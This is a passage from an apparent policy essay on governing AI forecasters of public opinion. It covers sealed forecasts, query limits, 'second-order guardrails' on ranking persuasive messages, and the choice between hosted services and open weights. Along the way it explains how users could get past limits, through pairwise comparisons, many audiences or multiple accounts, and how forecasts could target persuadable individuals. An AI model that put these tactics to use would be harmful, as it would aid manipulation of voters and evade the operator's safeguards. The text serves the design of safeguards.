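The simplest protection is to seal each forecast until the survey that will test it has finished. The operator can deposit it with an outside body, which releases it afterwards. Respondents can't react to a number they haven't seen, so the forecaster can reduce its error only by learning to predict their answers better. The deposited copy also proves that nobody changed the forecast after the results came in.

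People have a strong claim to see forecasts that will help set an AI system's values, since the forecasts are about them. They may want to object before the system acts, and they can't if the forecast is sealed until 2030. The operator of such a system should publish the method and its assumptions immediately. It should publish the numbers on dates fixed in advance, avoiding the weeks before any vote on the same question, and give expected support with a range but not the chance of winning.

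Fixed dates also prevent a kind of cheating that involves no false numbers. Suppose an operator has 12 versions of a forecaster, and their forecasts for one question have a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest will be about 8 points above the average. Publishing only that one would raise support by about 1.1 points at the rate Rothschild and Malhotra found, close to the 1.2 points a campaign gained in the earlier example by choosing the best of 12 messages. The operator should therefore name the version it will use before running it, and publish its forecasts whether or not they are welcome.

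Operators can measure the effect before a general release by showing the forecast to a random half of a sample. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a shift of 1.4 points takes about 1,800 people per group. The same trial gives an estimate of $\alpha$, which lets the operator score a public forecast fairly. Rearranging the drift formula gives support without the forecast:

$$s = \frac{R(f) - \alpha f}{1-\alpha}$$

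If the operator published a forecast of 60%, support came out at 51.4% and $\alpha$ is 0.14, then support would have been 50% without the forecast. The forecaster should therefore be held responsible for missing by 10 points rather than the observed 8.6 points.

### Which questions to answer

A forecaster that answers outsiders' questions can give them more than a published forecast would. How much more depends on the question:

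| Question | What an asker could do with the answer | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|
| Where will national opinion stand in 2030? | Pick causes that are already gaining | Answer anyone |
| How would this event change opinion? | Stage the event, or time it | Answer if nobody asking could arrange the event |
| Which of these messages works best? | Send the winner | Answer verified users, with limits |
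| How will this named person react? | Choose whom to approach and what to tell them | Refuse |

The position of the last two is debatable. For persuasion alone, ranking messages may be more useful than predicting individuals, because giving an AI system information about its listener increased its persuasive effect by only 0.43 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study. But predicting individuals also helps a persuader decide whom to contact. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* tested whether language models role-playing Serbian participants could predict those people's reactions to social media posts. The models scored 0.29 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

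If half of all people would react well to a message, and the model's mistakes are equally common in both directions, a score of 0.29 means it is right about 64.5% of the time. A campaign that sent 100,000 messages at random would reach 50,000 receptive people, while one that sent them only to people the model had picked would reach 64,500. The method needed no training data and little technical skill, so the main concern is how easily someone could repeat it across a whole population.

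Another problem is that telling people what an AI predicts about them can change what they do. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments based on Newcomb's problem. In the standard version, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the box and a smaller visible prize. The box contains a large prize only if the predictor expected the player to leave the visible one. In a repeated version with 201 participants, an AI that always predicted that players would take both became more accurate over time, because more players took both. An AI that always predicted that they would take only the closed box stayed about as accurate.

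Part of the reason may be that a player whom the AI always expects to take both boxes keeps finding the closed one empty, and so has good reason to take both. Political forecasts rarely come with payoffs like that, but acting on any prediction can help make it seem true. If a party's forecaster marks a person as unpersuadable and canvassers stop calling, the person hears no arguments from that party and the prediction looks right.

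A limit on the number of queries must be very strict to remove most of the gain from ranking messages. In the earlier example, the best of 1,000 messages added 2.4 points and the best of 12 added 1.2. An operator would have to allow only two messages per issue to reduce the gain to 0.4.

Giving less detailed answers is more effective. Suppose the service reports only whether a message scores above or below the average of a fixed set. Messages above that average score 0.8 standard deviations higher than it on average, so choosing one of them adds about 0.6 points in the same example, and submitting more messages doesn't increase that gain. A researcher who wants to know whether a leaflet is worth testing loses little from this restriction.

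The protection fails if users can choose what a message is compared with. A user who can compare messages in pairs needs only 999 queries to find the best of 1,000. Asking about many audiences also helps users get around the protection, because a message that beats the average in every age group is probably well above average overall. The operator therefore has to keep both the comparison set and the audience fixed.

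### Refusing to score as well as to write

A chatbot that refuses to write false claims about vaccines may still predict which of a user's own false claims would deter the most people from getting vaccinated, as GPT-4 did in a test by Hewitt and colleagues. They call limits on such predictions *second-order guardrails*, to distinguish them from limits on writing the messages, and propose exempting research and content moderation.

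The exemptions are necessary because the harmful request and the useful one can be identical. A moderator with 1,000 doubtful posts and time to review 50 needs to know which would do the most harm, and a propagandist choosing which of 1,000 posts to spread needs the same information. A filter that checks only the request can't distinguish the two, so the exemption has to depend on who is asking or where the posts came from. A service could score only posts that are already public. The moderator could still use it, but a propagandist would have to post each draft first, which takes time and leaves a record.

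Guardrails that cover a whole topic would also block health campaigns. In Stanford's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects*, Hewitt describes designing a study to increase trust in vaccines by simulating the experiment first and using the results to supplement intuition. Refusing every question about vaccine messages would prevent this, even though the messages are true and meant to protect people.

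The type of task doesn't distinguish research from persuasion, either. In the *Nature* version of their study, Hewitt and colleagues surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and perceived risks of these simulations, then used their archives of experiments to assess several of them. The uses included pilot testing, finding effects that need replication and choosing which intervention to run, which is the same task as choosing a campaign's best leaflet.

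An operator could give detailed rankings only to users who have registered a human study with an ethics board. This would add fairly little work for researchers, because good practice already requires them to check simulated answers against real ones. Stanford describes a method by the sociologist David Broska that starts with a small pilot study run on both people and a model. Campaigns test messages on people too, but few would want to register their drafts with an outside body. The condition would also exclude some honest users, such as small charities that turned to a forecaster because they couldn't afford a human study.

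A rule against generating manipulative content doesn't cover a forecaster, which generates only a number. A user can write messages with one tool and choose among them with another without breaking the rule. To close this gap, the rule has to name scoring, ranking and simulated audiences.

### Tables, services and open weights

An operator can share a forecaster as published tables, as a monitored service or as weights that anyone can download. Tables are the safest because readers can't use them to get a prediction for a new message. They suit national trends and the average effects that a value target needs. A table of thousands of individual messages with their predicted effects would be much riskier, since someone could train a copy of the forecaster on it.

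A monitored service lets users ask their own questions and lets the operator withdraw an answer, a feature or an account. The operator should watch for users who test dozens of rewordings of one message on one issue to find the most persuasive, especially shortly before a vote. Users can spread their queries across accounts, so monitoring works only if the operator checks who they are. Query limits do little to stop users from picking the most persuasive wording, but they make it harder to collect enough scores to train a copy of the model.

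The operator also has to show that the service's answers can be trusted. Hewitt told Stanford that newer models are harder to vet, because their training data include more recent studies and some models search the web. A service may therefore seem to predict a published result that it has actually looked up, so testers may need an archive of studies that have never been online. They should check accuracy for minority groups separately, since Nicole Meister, a Stanford graduate student, found that language models give less varied answers than people and can "misportray and flatten a lot of groups". Meister's team improved the answers by giving the model a group's real opinions on related questions. A service that lets users upload their own polling may therefore give a well-funded campaign better forecasts than anyone else.

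Publishing a model's weights removes all of these controls and can't be undone. Good open forecasters already exist, including the general open-weight models that did well in Hewitt and colleagues' tests and the fine-tuned forecaster from Kolluri and colleagues, which anyone can download along with its data and code. On unseen studies, the fine-tuned model beat GPT-4o by 13% at matching the spread of people's answers. Its 14 billion parameters take up about 28 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a single high-end graphics card. The data may matter more than the weights in the long run, because anyone can use the data to fine-tune a stronger open model when one appears.

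Limits on a hosted service can therefore prevent only the persuasion that its lead over open models would add. If both rank the same $k$ messages, that is

$$\text{gain prevented} \approx (r_{\text{hosted}} - r_{\text{open}}) \times \sigma \times e_k$$

Suppose the open model's predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with true effects and the hosted model's have a correlation of 0.5. With 12 messages and a spread of 1.5 points, the hosted model's provider prevents a gain of about 0.24 points by refusing to rank them. Preventing so small a gain hardly justifies turning away health campaigns and researchers. If the hosted model's correlation is 0.8, refusing prevents a gain of nearly 1 point, and strict limits are easier to defend.

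The operator should measure both correlations on the same unpublished experiments, and again whenever a strong open model comes out. If the lead over open models has shrunk, it can relax the service's limits. Releasing the weights needs a stricter test, since users could then fine-tune the model, search without limits and continue even after someone discovers a new way to misuse it. An operator that isn't sure can publish tables first and open a service later, but it can't restrict access again once it has released the weights.

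None of these controls restrains the operator. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss *performative power*, a measure of how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. If a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. A company that owns both a forecaster and a popular feed or chatbot can choose messages, deliver them and observe the results without asking anyone for access. The company's staff should need the same approval as outsiders to rank messages, and an independent auditor should be able to read the log of their queries.
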